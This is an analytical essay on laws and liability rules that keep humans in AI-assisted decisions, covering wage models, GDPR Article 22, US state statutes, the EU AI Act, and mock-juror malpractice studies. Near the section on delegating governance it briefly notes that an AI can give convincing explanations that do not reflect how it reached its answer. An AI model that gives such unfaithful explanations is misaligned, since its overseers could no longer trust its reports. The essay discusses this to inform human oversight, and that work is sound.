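The best expert's pay falls from 2.00 to 1.24 because she can no longer apply her knowledge to more problems by supervising AI agents, and because most people now get free help from the AI instead of paying for hers. Garicano (2025) calls this the "Great Compression" in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*.

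A legal requirement alone can therefore keep everyone employed while sharply reducing the reward for expertise. In the example, people who can solve fewer than about 73% of problems all earn the same, so learning more raises their pay only if it takes them past that point. If pay worked like this in medicine, fewer people would choose to spend ten years training. Employers would still have a person for every decision, but those people would be less able to notice when the AI was wrong. Licensing rules could force them to train anyway, but they would be training for the licence rather than for the higher pay that skill used to bring.

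Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is lower with the requirement, when the AI can only advise, than when the AI is autonomous. But in the example, everyone who can solve fewer than about 92% of problems earns more with the requirement than under abundant autonomous AI, including some people who know more than the AI.

### What the wage model leaves out

The model probably understates what people could add if the law didn't require their involvement. In the model, anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one, so a person who knows less than the AI can never solve a problem that the AI can't. In practice, a hospital might still pay doctors to handle the rare cases where they do better than the software.

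The model also overstates the value of experts by assuming that workers always know when they have failed to solve a problem, and so when to ask for help. An AI may give a wrong diagnosis with no sign of error, and someone then has to search for the failures among all the successes. When autonomous AI is free in the model, the best expert's wage stays at 2.00 whether the AI can solve 85% of problems or 99.9%, because she supervises more agents as the AI improves, reaching 2,000 at 99.9%. Far fewer people would then know more than the AI, and once it could solve every problem, even the best expert would have nothing to add.

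The second regime also depends on problems staying scarce, and they may not. Garicano considers what happens if entrepreneurs can create new problems for AI to solve at a cost *C* each. This cost covers specifying the task, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. If *C* is less than the value of the AI's work, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until compute is scarce again, and people keep their jobs without any legal requirement. For example, firms too small to afford a lawyer might start having every contract reviewed.

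Garicano concludes that wages then stay positive but could be very low. If the AI's work on a problem is worth 0.85 and creating the problem costs 0.60, the price of compute is 0.25. A person who can solve half the problems, and asks the AI when she gets stuck, earns about 0.19. That is much less than the 0.62 she earned before AI, or the 0.85 she would earn if the law required a human act.

### How many decisions can one person sign?

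Ide and Talamàs assume that each problem takes all of one person's working time. This assumption is reasonable if the person does the work and the AI helps, but not if the AI does the work and the person only signs.

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 treatment plans a day. If a doctor spends 20 minutes on each plan, she can approve 24 in an eight-hour day, and the clinic needs 42 doctors. At 30 seconds per plan, she can approve 960, and the clinic needs little more than one doctor. In both cases, the law is the same and a doctor signs every plan.

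Faster signing raises signers' pay only while signatures are scarce. Suppose that 100 people have the right to sign, there are 1,000 problems, and the AI's work on each is worth 0.85. If each person can sign only one, each earns 0.85, and 900 problems go unsolved for lack of a signature. If each can sign five, signatures are still scarce and each person earns 4.25. But if each can sign 20, together they could sign 2,000, twice as many as needed. They then compete for work, and the price of a signature falls towards the value of the few seconds it takes. Most of the income goes to the owners of the problems, as it would if the AI were autonomous.

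Signers can avoid this by limiting their own numbers. If only 40 of the 100 had a licence, they could sign 800 of the 1,000 problems, and each would earn 17. Their income would depend on how few licences existed, not on how well they checked.

A rule that only requires a person's signature may protect very few jobs. To protect more, it would have to limit how many decisions each person can sign or set a minimum time for each one. Such limits might also make the checks more careful, but only if people used the extra time to look for errors.

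### Would the requirement last?

The wage calculation depends on the legal requirement being permanent, but many people would have reasons to remove it. When each of the 100 signers could sign only one problem, 900 problems worth 0.85 each went unsolved. If those problems were patients, they would be waiting for treatment that an AI could already provide. Hospitals would want to treat them, and the AI's developers would want to sell the service. The best experts might also want the requirement removed, since in the example they earn 2.00 without it and 1.24 with it.

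Everyone whose job depends on signing would be on the other side. They have more to lose than any single patient has to gain, and they are easier to organise. The public might also support them. Some customers may want a person for their own reasons, whatever the law requires. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano contrasts the economist Alex Imas's argument about this kind of demand with his own argument about how firms organise work.

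The two assumptions are also connected, because the pressure to repeal a requirement depends on how long each signature takes. If a doctor must spend 20 minutes on every plan, the requirement supports many jobs but creates queues and high costs, which give people a reason to campaign against it. If she can approve a plan in 30 seconds, hardly anyone will campaign against it, but the clinic will need only one or two doctors. The requirements most likely to survive may therefore be those that employ the fewest people and give them the least time to consider each decision.

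## Which decisions must a person make by law?

Laws that require a human decision-maker rarely set a minimum time for each case, so many of them would let a doctor or manager sign off on a decision after 30 seconds. They differ mainly in what the person has to do. Some allow only humans to hold a particular office. Others forbid organisations from leaving a decision to software alone, give people the right to have a human review a decision, or require only that someone be able to oversee the system and stop it.

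### Offices reserved for human beings

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every board member to be a "natural person," meaning a human being rather than a company. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. Neither rule governs how directors reach their decisions. A director who always voted as an AI recommended might breach other duties, but would still hold the office.

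Constitutions likewise give judicial power to judges, generally with the unstated assumption that judges are human. France has had a more explicit limit since 1978. A court assessing someone's conduct may not base its decision on automated processing designed to evaluate that person's personality.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison him or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Judges can almost always cite the seriousness of the crime or the defendant's record, so the score could still influence a sentence that the judge has explained on other grounds.

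### Bans on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's highest court treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

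There are three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

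The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million under this article. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing, and says people now take part in the decisions and drivers can challenge them.

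The ban is harder to apply when a person takes part in the decision but relies on a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. One applicant asked SCHUFA to explain her score after a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA declined to give details, arguing that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The EU court therefore applied the law to SCHUFA, the company whose score largely determined the outcome, even though the bank had formal authority over the loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant might not have been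 able to find out how her score was calculated, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

Under this reasoning, as scores become more accurate, it makes more sense for a loan officer to follow them but becomes harder to show that she plays a real part in the decision. Suppose she studies every file and finds that a very accurate score is nearly always right. She will refuse almost everyone with a low score, just as an officer who never opened the files would. The court didn't say how strongly a lender may draw on a score, or whether careful agreement counts as drawing strongly.

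In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. Under the proposal, such a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would make the contract exception much easier to use, since a bank could almost always have employed someone to decide. The customer could still ask for a person to review the decision afterwards.

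California has passed narrower bans for health insurance and for dismissals. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that. Software can still approve a claim by itself, so the law requires a human only for the decisions most likely to hurt the patient. The law also protects patients from the insurer's conflict of interest, as well as from inaccurate software. An insurer saves money when it refuses care, so its software could serve the insurer's goals very well and still be bad for patients.

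Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act," on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other evidence, such as the person's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

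The requirement for other evidence is more demanding than a right to override. Amazon's lawyer told a federal labour agency in 2018 that a company system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. The company responded that supervisors could override the process. Under SB 947, an override power that a supervisor hadn't used would not be enough. But other evidence can add little if it comes from the same source, such as a manager's poor evaluation based on the productivity figures the system had already used. Counting that evaluation as separate evidence would be a mistake similar to that of the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

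### Human review on request

Britain has largely replaced its ban with a right to human review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it follows the safeguards in Article 22C, which have applied since 5 February 2026. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

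A British lender can therefore let software refuse a loan and involve a person only if the applicant asks, whereas an EU lender can do this only under one of the exceptions. The rules don't apply in either place if a person takes a meaningful part in the original decision.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers consequential decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. When AI has materially influenced a decision against someone, the organisation must explain the AI's role within 30 days. The person may then ask for a "meaningful human review," which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable."

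The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for this process on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the organisation must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI may not assist the reviewer. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the August draft also required, where feasible, a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker and not their subordinate. Companies have some time to prepare because the rules are not yet final. A court has also barred the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the court rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

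California's privacy rules, which take effect on the same day, require a business to let people either opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that assess only a person's ability and don't unlawfully discriminate. California's rules apply only when software replaces human involvement, while Colorado's apply whenever the software's output has more than a trivial effect on the decision.

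The advantage of review on request over universal sign-off grows as AI improves. Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors she sees. If she reviews every rejection, she corrects 12 errors, and she does more good than harm only if she wrongly reverses fewer than 12 of the 980 correct rejections, or about 1.2%. If only 100 applicants ask for a review, including 15 of the 20 wrongly rejected, she corrects 9 errors, and she does more good than harm as long as she wrongly reverses fewer than 9 of the 85 correct rejections she sees, or about 10.6%.

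Appeals help because applicants know things about their own lives that the software may have missed. This benefit disappears if people appeal whether or not they have a good case. Appeals also don't help people who don't know that the software made a mistake or who have no time to appeal. Nobody is likely to appeal against the approval of a loan that the lender should have refused.

### Systems that a person must be able to oversee

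Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve individual decisions. High-risk AI includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These obligations were due to start in August 2026. Most companies now have until December 2027, according to *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026).

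The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for some police and border work.

The US Department of Defense takes a similar approach to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Its Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon.

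Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems don't need this extra approval, including those that protect a base or ship from incoming missiles while an operator supervises. Waiting for a person to approve each shot could make these defences useless.

### When human involvement counts as meaningful

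A law that treats decisions differently when a human is involved gives organisations a reason to add a human who does very little. SmarterArticles cites the researcher Ben Wagner, who in 2019 used the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a person rubber-stamps the machine's decisions and rules written for fully automated decisions no longer apply. Lawmakers and regulators have responded by specifying what the person must know and be able to do, and sometimes what the organisation must be able to prove.

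| Rule | What the person must know | What the person must have power to do | What the organisation must be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | All the relevant data, under regulators' guidance | Change the decision | How far, and at what stage, people take part |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Not specified | Intervene when someone asks | That the safeguards are in place |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Technical documentation and logs |
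| California SB 1120 | The treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Decide what is medically necessary | Access to the software for official audits |
| California SB 947 | Evidence beyond the system's output | Reject an output | A written notice to the worker that a human corroborated the output |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (review) | The primary evidence, and the output's purpose, limits and main factors | Approve, modify or override the decision | Compliance records, kept for three years |
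| US Directive 3000.09 | How the weapon works and its current status | Exercise judgement over force, and switch functions on and off | Realistic test results and, for many autonomous weapons, senior approval |

Automation bias, which Article 14 names, means following a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. Colorado addresses the same problem by requiring a reviewer who "does not default to the system output." Compliance is hard to prove, because a reviewer who always agrees with the system may have reviewed its output carefully or not at all.

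Colorado's November rules deal with proof in more detail. If an employer looks at software's score, ranking or recommendation for a job applicant before or during a hiring decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. Staney describes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager interviews the candidates, reads their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review, which wouldn't exist if the manager had simply hired the top-ranked candidate.

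An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently analysed substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise. The employer can also cite a decision that departed from the AI's output. This second kind of evidence may become less useful as AI improves, because a careful manager will disagree with a better system less often. An employer might then encourage a few unnecessary overrides to build a record, and the applicants affected would get worse decisions.

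The US Chamber of Commerce has asked Colorado to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard and to give companies at least a year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A narrower presumption would reduce paperwork, but a rejected applicant has almost no way to show that a manager merely followed a score, because the employer holds nearly all the evidence about how its managers decide.

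British law leaves more open. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement," and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement. They could set a demanding standard or accept a fairly superficial check.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued for a demanding standard of human review in its September 2026 report on AI. As Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission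 and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The report doesn't bind the government, which made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The committee's standard of independence sometimes conflicts with accuracy. A reviewer who examines the evidence before seeing the AI's answer is more likely to form her own view. But a law that requires her to think independently can't make her view more accurate, and if the AI is much better than she is, she should usually abandon her view when they disagree.

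None of the rules in the table explicitly requires an organisation to measure whether its reviewers improve decisions. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that such policies often assign people tasks that evidence suggests they can't perform reliably. The policies may also give false reassurance about a flawed system.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

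If human review doesn't reliably make decisions more accurate, a right to it needs some other justification. Defenders of this right usually appeal to dignity or to contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively.

The argument from dignity is that no one's life should be changed by a process that treats them only as data. A judge can listen to a defendant, understand what prison means to a human being and take responsibility in person for sending him there. The philosopher John Tasioulas has argued that being judged by a fellow human who can answer for the decision involves a valuable reciprocity. On this view, a defendant loses something when a machine sentences him, even if a good judge would have chosen the same sentence.

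The argument from dignity supports requiring human decisions in far fewer cases than the law now does. An applicant gains no obvious dignity when an unseen employee approves a loan refusal in five seconds, and human officials have treated people as files for centuries. Dignity in Tasioulas's sense requires a person to hear someone's case and be answerable to them, which makes sense in a criminal trial but would be excessive for most credit applications.

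Contestability applies more widely. Crick points out that the person affected by a decision matters as well as the person reviewing the system's output. The affected person must know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the decision, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. A rejected rental applicant may know that the system confused her with someone who has the same name, but this doesn't help her if nobody is required to consider her challenge.

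It is less clear that whoever hears the challenge must be human. A second AI, built by a different organisation, could correct the confusion over the name at any hour and give written reasons. The best argument for a human is that some challenges concern the rule rather than the facts. A tenant might admit that she missed three rent payments but argue that those she missed while in hospital should not count. Someone then has to decide whether to make an exception or change the rule, and people may reasonably want a person who answers to the public to have that power.

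In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a person make the decision. He considers four possible justifications: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in participating and receiving reasons, that machines don't treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions harm others or society. He concludes that none supports such a right, because machines are sometimes more accurate and human decision-makers can also be opaque, careless or reliant on crude generalisations.

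Huq instead proposes a legally enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision." A person could challenge a system in court for errors, discrimination or breaches of privacy, but could not insist that a human make the decision. The main advantage is that a successful challenge could fix a fault for everyone. If a benefits system misreads the income of seasonal workers, correcting the system helps all of them, while an appeal to a human reviewer helps only those who appeal.

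But an individual would find such a right difficult to use. The tenant can prove that the landlord's system mistook her for someone else, but she can't easily prove that it makes too many mistakes about thousands of strangers. Statistical calibration is also a weak requirement. If 20% of defendants commit another crime, a system that gives every defendant a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which defendants are more likely to reoffend. Courts would need to demand much more than calibration, and they would need access to data that companies prefer to keep secret.

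Huq's criticism is also stronger against a rule requiring a human decision than against a right to one, which people may decline. With such a right, patients could accept the more accurate machine's decision or choose a doctor and accept the extra risk. That seems reasonable when the person choosing bears most of the consequences. But in bail cases, if defendants thought judges were more lenient than the machine, dangerous defendants would have the most reason to choose a judge, and other people would bear much of the risk.

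### Which rules would survive clearly superior AI?

If AI became more accurate than any available person in every type of case, rules that require a human solely to catch errors would lose their justification. Rules that require a person to approve or corroborate every decision would be the most vulnerable, since they cost the most and would tend to make decisions worse. The British reform and the European Commission's proposal already make it easier to use software first and provide a person later.

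SB 1120 is more likely to last than most of these rules because the AI it restricts belongs to the insurer. Patients could still want a physician to decide if they doubted that the software served their interests. An independent AI that worked for the patient, or strict control over the insurer's software, might eventually provide the same protection. Until then, evidence that the insurer's AI is more accurate would not be enough to justify dropping the physician requirement.

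Rights of appeal are easier to defend, since only some people use them and those people may have information that the system lacks. If AI is more accurate than the human reviewer, Colorado's ban on AI assistance during the review would be harder to justify. It keeps her from deferring to a machine, but it also makes her decide without the more accurate advice. A state might do better to let her consult an AI system other than the one used by the original decision-maker.

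Even if an AI is more accurate than people, the case for requiring that someone be able to stop it is almost as strong. An AI that usually performs well can still receive corrupted data, be attacked or pursue a goal that its owners specified badly. Article 14's stop function addresses such cases without requiring anyone to second-guess each output. The Pentagon could also easily keep its wording, because officials could decide that a lower level of human judgement is "appropriate" when the weapon is better.

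Of the rules that require a human decision-maker, those that reserve public offices for people depend least on whether people are more accurate than AI. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI to expert government agencies, which already know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them. American lawmakers can delegate power to an agency, but they must give it an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit when they hand over major questions. Courts can check whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered all the evidence, even if they can't tell whether its conclusion was right. Caputo suggests that some choices, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need to stay with humans or with AI under close human instruction.

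The comparison shows that people can sensibly keep authority over a decision-maker that knows more than they do. It also suggests that they might use that authority to set goals, decide what to delegate and change the rules, rather than to approve thousands of individual outputs. But a court can question an agency's officials and examine its records to see whether its stated reasons were the real ones, whereas an AI can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A judge who can't tell would be reviewing the explanation rather than the decision.

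## Does liability keep people in the decision or push them out?

Even where no statute requires a person's approval, the threat of a lawsuit can give a hospital a reason to keep a doctor in the decision. Software can't pay compensation, so someone else has to. But the same threat can make the doctor afraid to disagree with the software, and she then loses much of her real authority even though the decision is still formally hers.

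### Who pays for a mistake?

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone to whom the careless person owed a duty. A patient who sues a doctor must generally prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care, rather than just made the wrong choice, and that this failure caused the injury.

The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a competent professional. An English doctor usually meets it if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). Since a 1997 case, that opinion must also have a logical basis.

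Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software is not an employee, so a hospital isn't vicariously liable for an AI's errors. But a patient can still sue the hospital directly for failing to provide a safe system of care.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. The patient usually has to prove the defect, but often doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

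### When a doctor and an AI disagree

Suppose a man comes to hospital with chest pain. The AI diagnoses a heart attack and recommends a blood thinner, but the doctor suspects a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. If she follows the AI's advice and there is a tear, the drug may make him bleed to death. If she rejects the advice and he is having a heart attack, the delay may damage his heart.

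The doctor's legal position depends on what other doctors do as well as who was right. Berz argues that a doctor can normally rely on an approved tool endorsed by a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for England's health service. Relying on it is harder to defend if the doctor used the tool outside its intended purpose or ignored signs of a tear. If she rejected correct advice, the AI's better average record doesn't by itself make her negligent.

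| | AI use is optional | AI use is the professional norm |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the AI, and it is wrong | Defensible if the tool is approved for this use and the other evidence didn't contradict it | Easier to defend, unless she ignored clear warning signs |
| She rejects the AI, and it is right | Defensible if responsible doctors would have shared her suspicion | She must point to something about this patient or a known limit of the tool |
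| She never consults the AI | Usually not negligent | She must explain why |

If the doctor was negligent, her hospital pays as her employer. If she reasonably followed bad AI advice, the patient may get nothing from her or the hospital unless the hospital was itself at fault. Otherwise, he would have to prove that the software was defective, which is difficult when even its designers can't explain its output.

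*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows an AI system's wrong advice about chest pain. She is following her department's guideline by using the system, and she believes it is more accurate than the average cardiologist. Holm and colleagues argue that most doctors in her position would not be negligent, because the hospital has given them little time and good reason to trust the system.

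### Could malpractice law squeeze doctors out?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once AI is demonstrably better at diagnosis, American malpractice law will require doctors and hospitals to use it. A doctor who overrode the AI would be taking a "terrible malpractice risk." Hospitals would then need fewer diagnosticians and train fewer. As fewer doctors made independent diagnoses, AI systems would increasingly learn from cases that AI had diagnosed, and people might not notice the AI's mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues call this a "diagnostic monoculture."

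Courts have often required new technology before a profession had fully adopted it. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few competitors supplied radios either. Failing to X-ray a suspected fracture became negligent soon after X-rays arrived. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to spread more easily than most medical equipment because even a small clinic can use it over the internet.

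Courts can also require a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat would halve deaths during labour. Later studies undermined that prediction, but doctors who hadn't used monitoring continued to lose malpractice cases.

Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use a more accurate AI tool only if it also has regulatory approval, the endorsement of a body such as NICE, and enough transparency for them to judge when it applies. An AI that is better on average may not be better than every doctor or for every patient. But Berz accepts that using AI may eventually become ordinary professional practice, after which a doctor would need to justify departing from it. She therefore disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues mostly about what must happen before doctors have a duty to use AI.

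Her analysis also concerns English law and excludes generative AI, such as language models. An American jury might more readily expect a doctor to use AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that the safest use of AI for now is to confirm a doctor's judgement. She thinks jurors may come to see following AI advice as reasonable even when it departs from standard care.

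A duty to use AI doesn't in itself remove the doctor from the decision, because she could consult the AI and still decide for herself. Whether she would risk overruling it depends on how courts treat doctors who do.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

Few real cases have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed 1,356 responses. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

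*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| Average rating of the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
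|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the high dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the high dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows compare doctors who gave the same standard dose. In 2020, the doctor scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had supported that dose. The AI's support also raised the score by 1.22 points for the high dose. Giving the standard dose rather than the high one raised it by only 0.68 points, so the AI's agreement protected a doctor more than following standard practice did.

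Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American results as a successful replication, and the pattern is the same. But the AI's support raised reasonableness ratings by only 0.42 points in the later American sample, about a third as much as in the earlier sample. Jurors may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. The ratings also measure reasonableness, not verdicts, and all come from one cancer case.

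According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more directly about liability by having more than 1,300 participants judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case involving bleeding in a patient's brain, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI, 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% did when the AI had found it.

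Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third if they were told how often the AI's "nothing found" results were wrong. A defence lawyer could cite that error rate at trial, but doing so would probably help less with a better AI, because its error rate would be lower.

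These verdicts give a doctor a reason to follow advice she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose a court would hold her liable for 75% of the injuries she causes by rejecting correct advice, but only 50% of those she causes by following incorrect advice. If both mistakes would do equal harm, the patient is better off if she overrides the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But she minimises her own liability by overriding it only when she is more than 60% sure it is wrong.

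Doctors and judges often override good algorithms in the wrong cases, so some of this pressure to agree with the AI could make decisions more accurate. But the pressure is just as strong when a doctor has a good reason to disagree. In radiology, it mostly pushes doctors to accept the AI's alarms, because a patient may die if a radiologist dismisses a correct one, while a patient whose radiologist accepts a false alarm usually just gets another scan and has no reason to sue. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that patients bear the anxiety and cost of this unnecessary follow-up.

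Changing how the radiologist works can reduce the penalty. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, again involving a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had breached her duty if she read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. An independent first reading therefore gives the hospital some legal protection, but it takes time that the AI was supposed to save, and the radiologist in the experiment missed the bleed either way.

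None of these mock jurors heard opposing expert witnesses or discussed the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims are also settled without a trial. But lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can affect doctors who never appear in court.

### Would requiring a doctor's participation help?

Froomkin and colleagues propose that the standard of care should require meaningful human participation in diagnosis, to prevent a diagnostic monoculture. A hospital that left diagnosis to AI alone would then be negligent, even if the AI was more accurate than doctors. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the AI and the doctors. They also recognise that society's interest in keeping human judgement can conflict with a patient's interest in the most accurate diagnosis.

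Some evidence supports their concern about losing independent human diagnoses. Berz cites a 2025 study, led by Max Planck researchers, that covered more than 40,000 diagnoses across 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI systems made different mistakes. As with averaged forecasts, though, doctors' diagnoses can improve accuracy without doctors having the power to overrule the AI.

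AI systems could also learn from what happens to patients instead of from doctors' opinions, which would make them less dependent on human diagnoses. But if every hospital follows an AI that always recommends the same treatment, nobody will find out whether another treatment would have worked better.

Requiring a doctor to take part would do little to preserve independent diagnosis if she still faced a penalty for disagreeing with the AI. She would sign the AI's diagnosis, and the records would contain only the AI's view. To get useful information from her, the law would also have to protect her when she reasonably overrides the AI and the outcome is bad. Alternatively, hospitals could have doctors diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's answer. This would reveal some of the AI's mistakes and require far fewer doctors than involving one in every case.

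### The moral crumple zone

People may blame a doctor for an error that she had little chance of preventing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human operator, she absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Another reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters.

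Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged the employee but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been watching a video on her phone. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking.

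Blame for an AI's actions may also fall on the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for incidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the person using the AI instead of moving it all to the company that deployed it.

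Being partly at fault can cost a victim far more than their share of the blame. Suppose a jury finds that a victim who lost $100,000 was 1% at fault. Most American states would reduce the compensation to $99,000, but a few would award nothing.

### Do firms want someone to blame?

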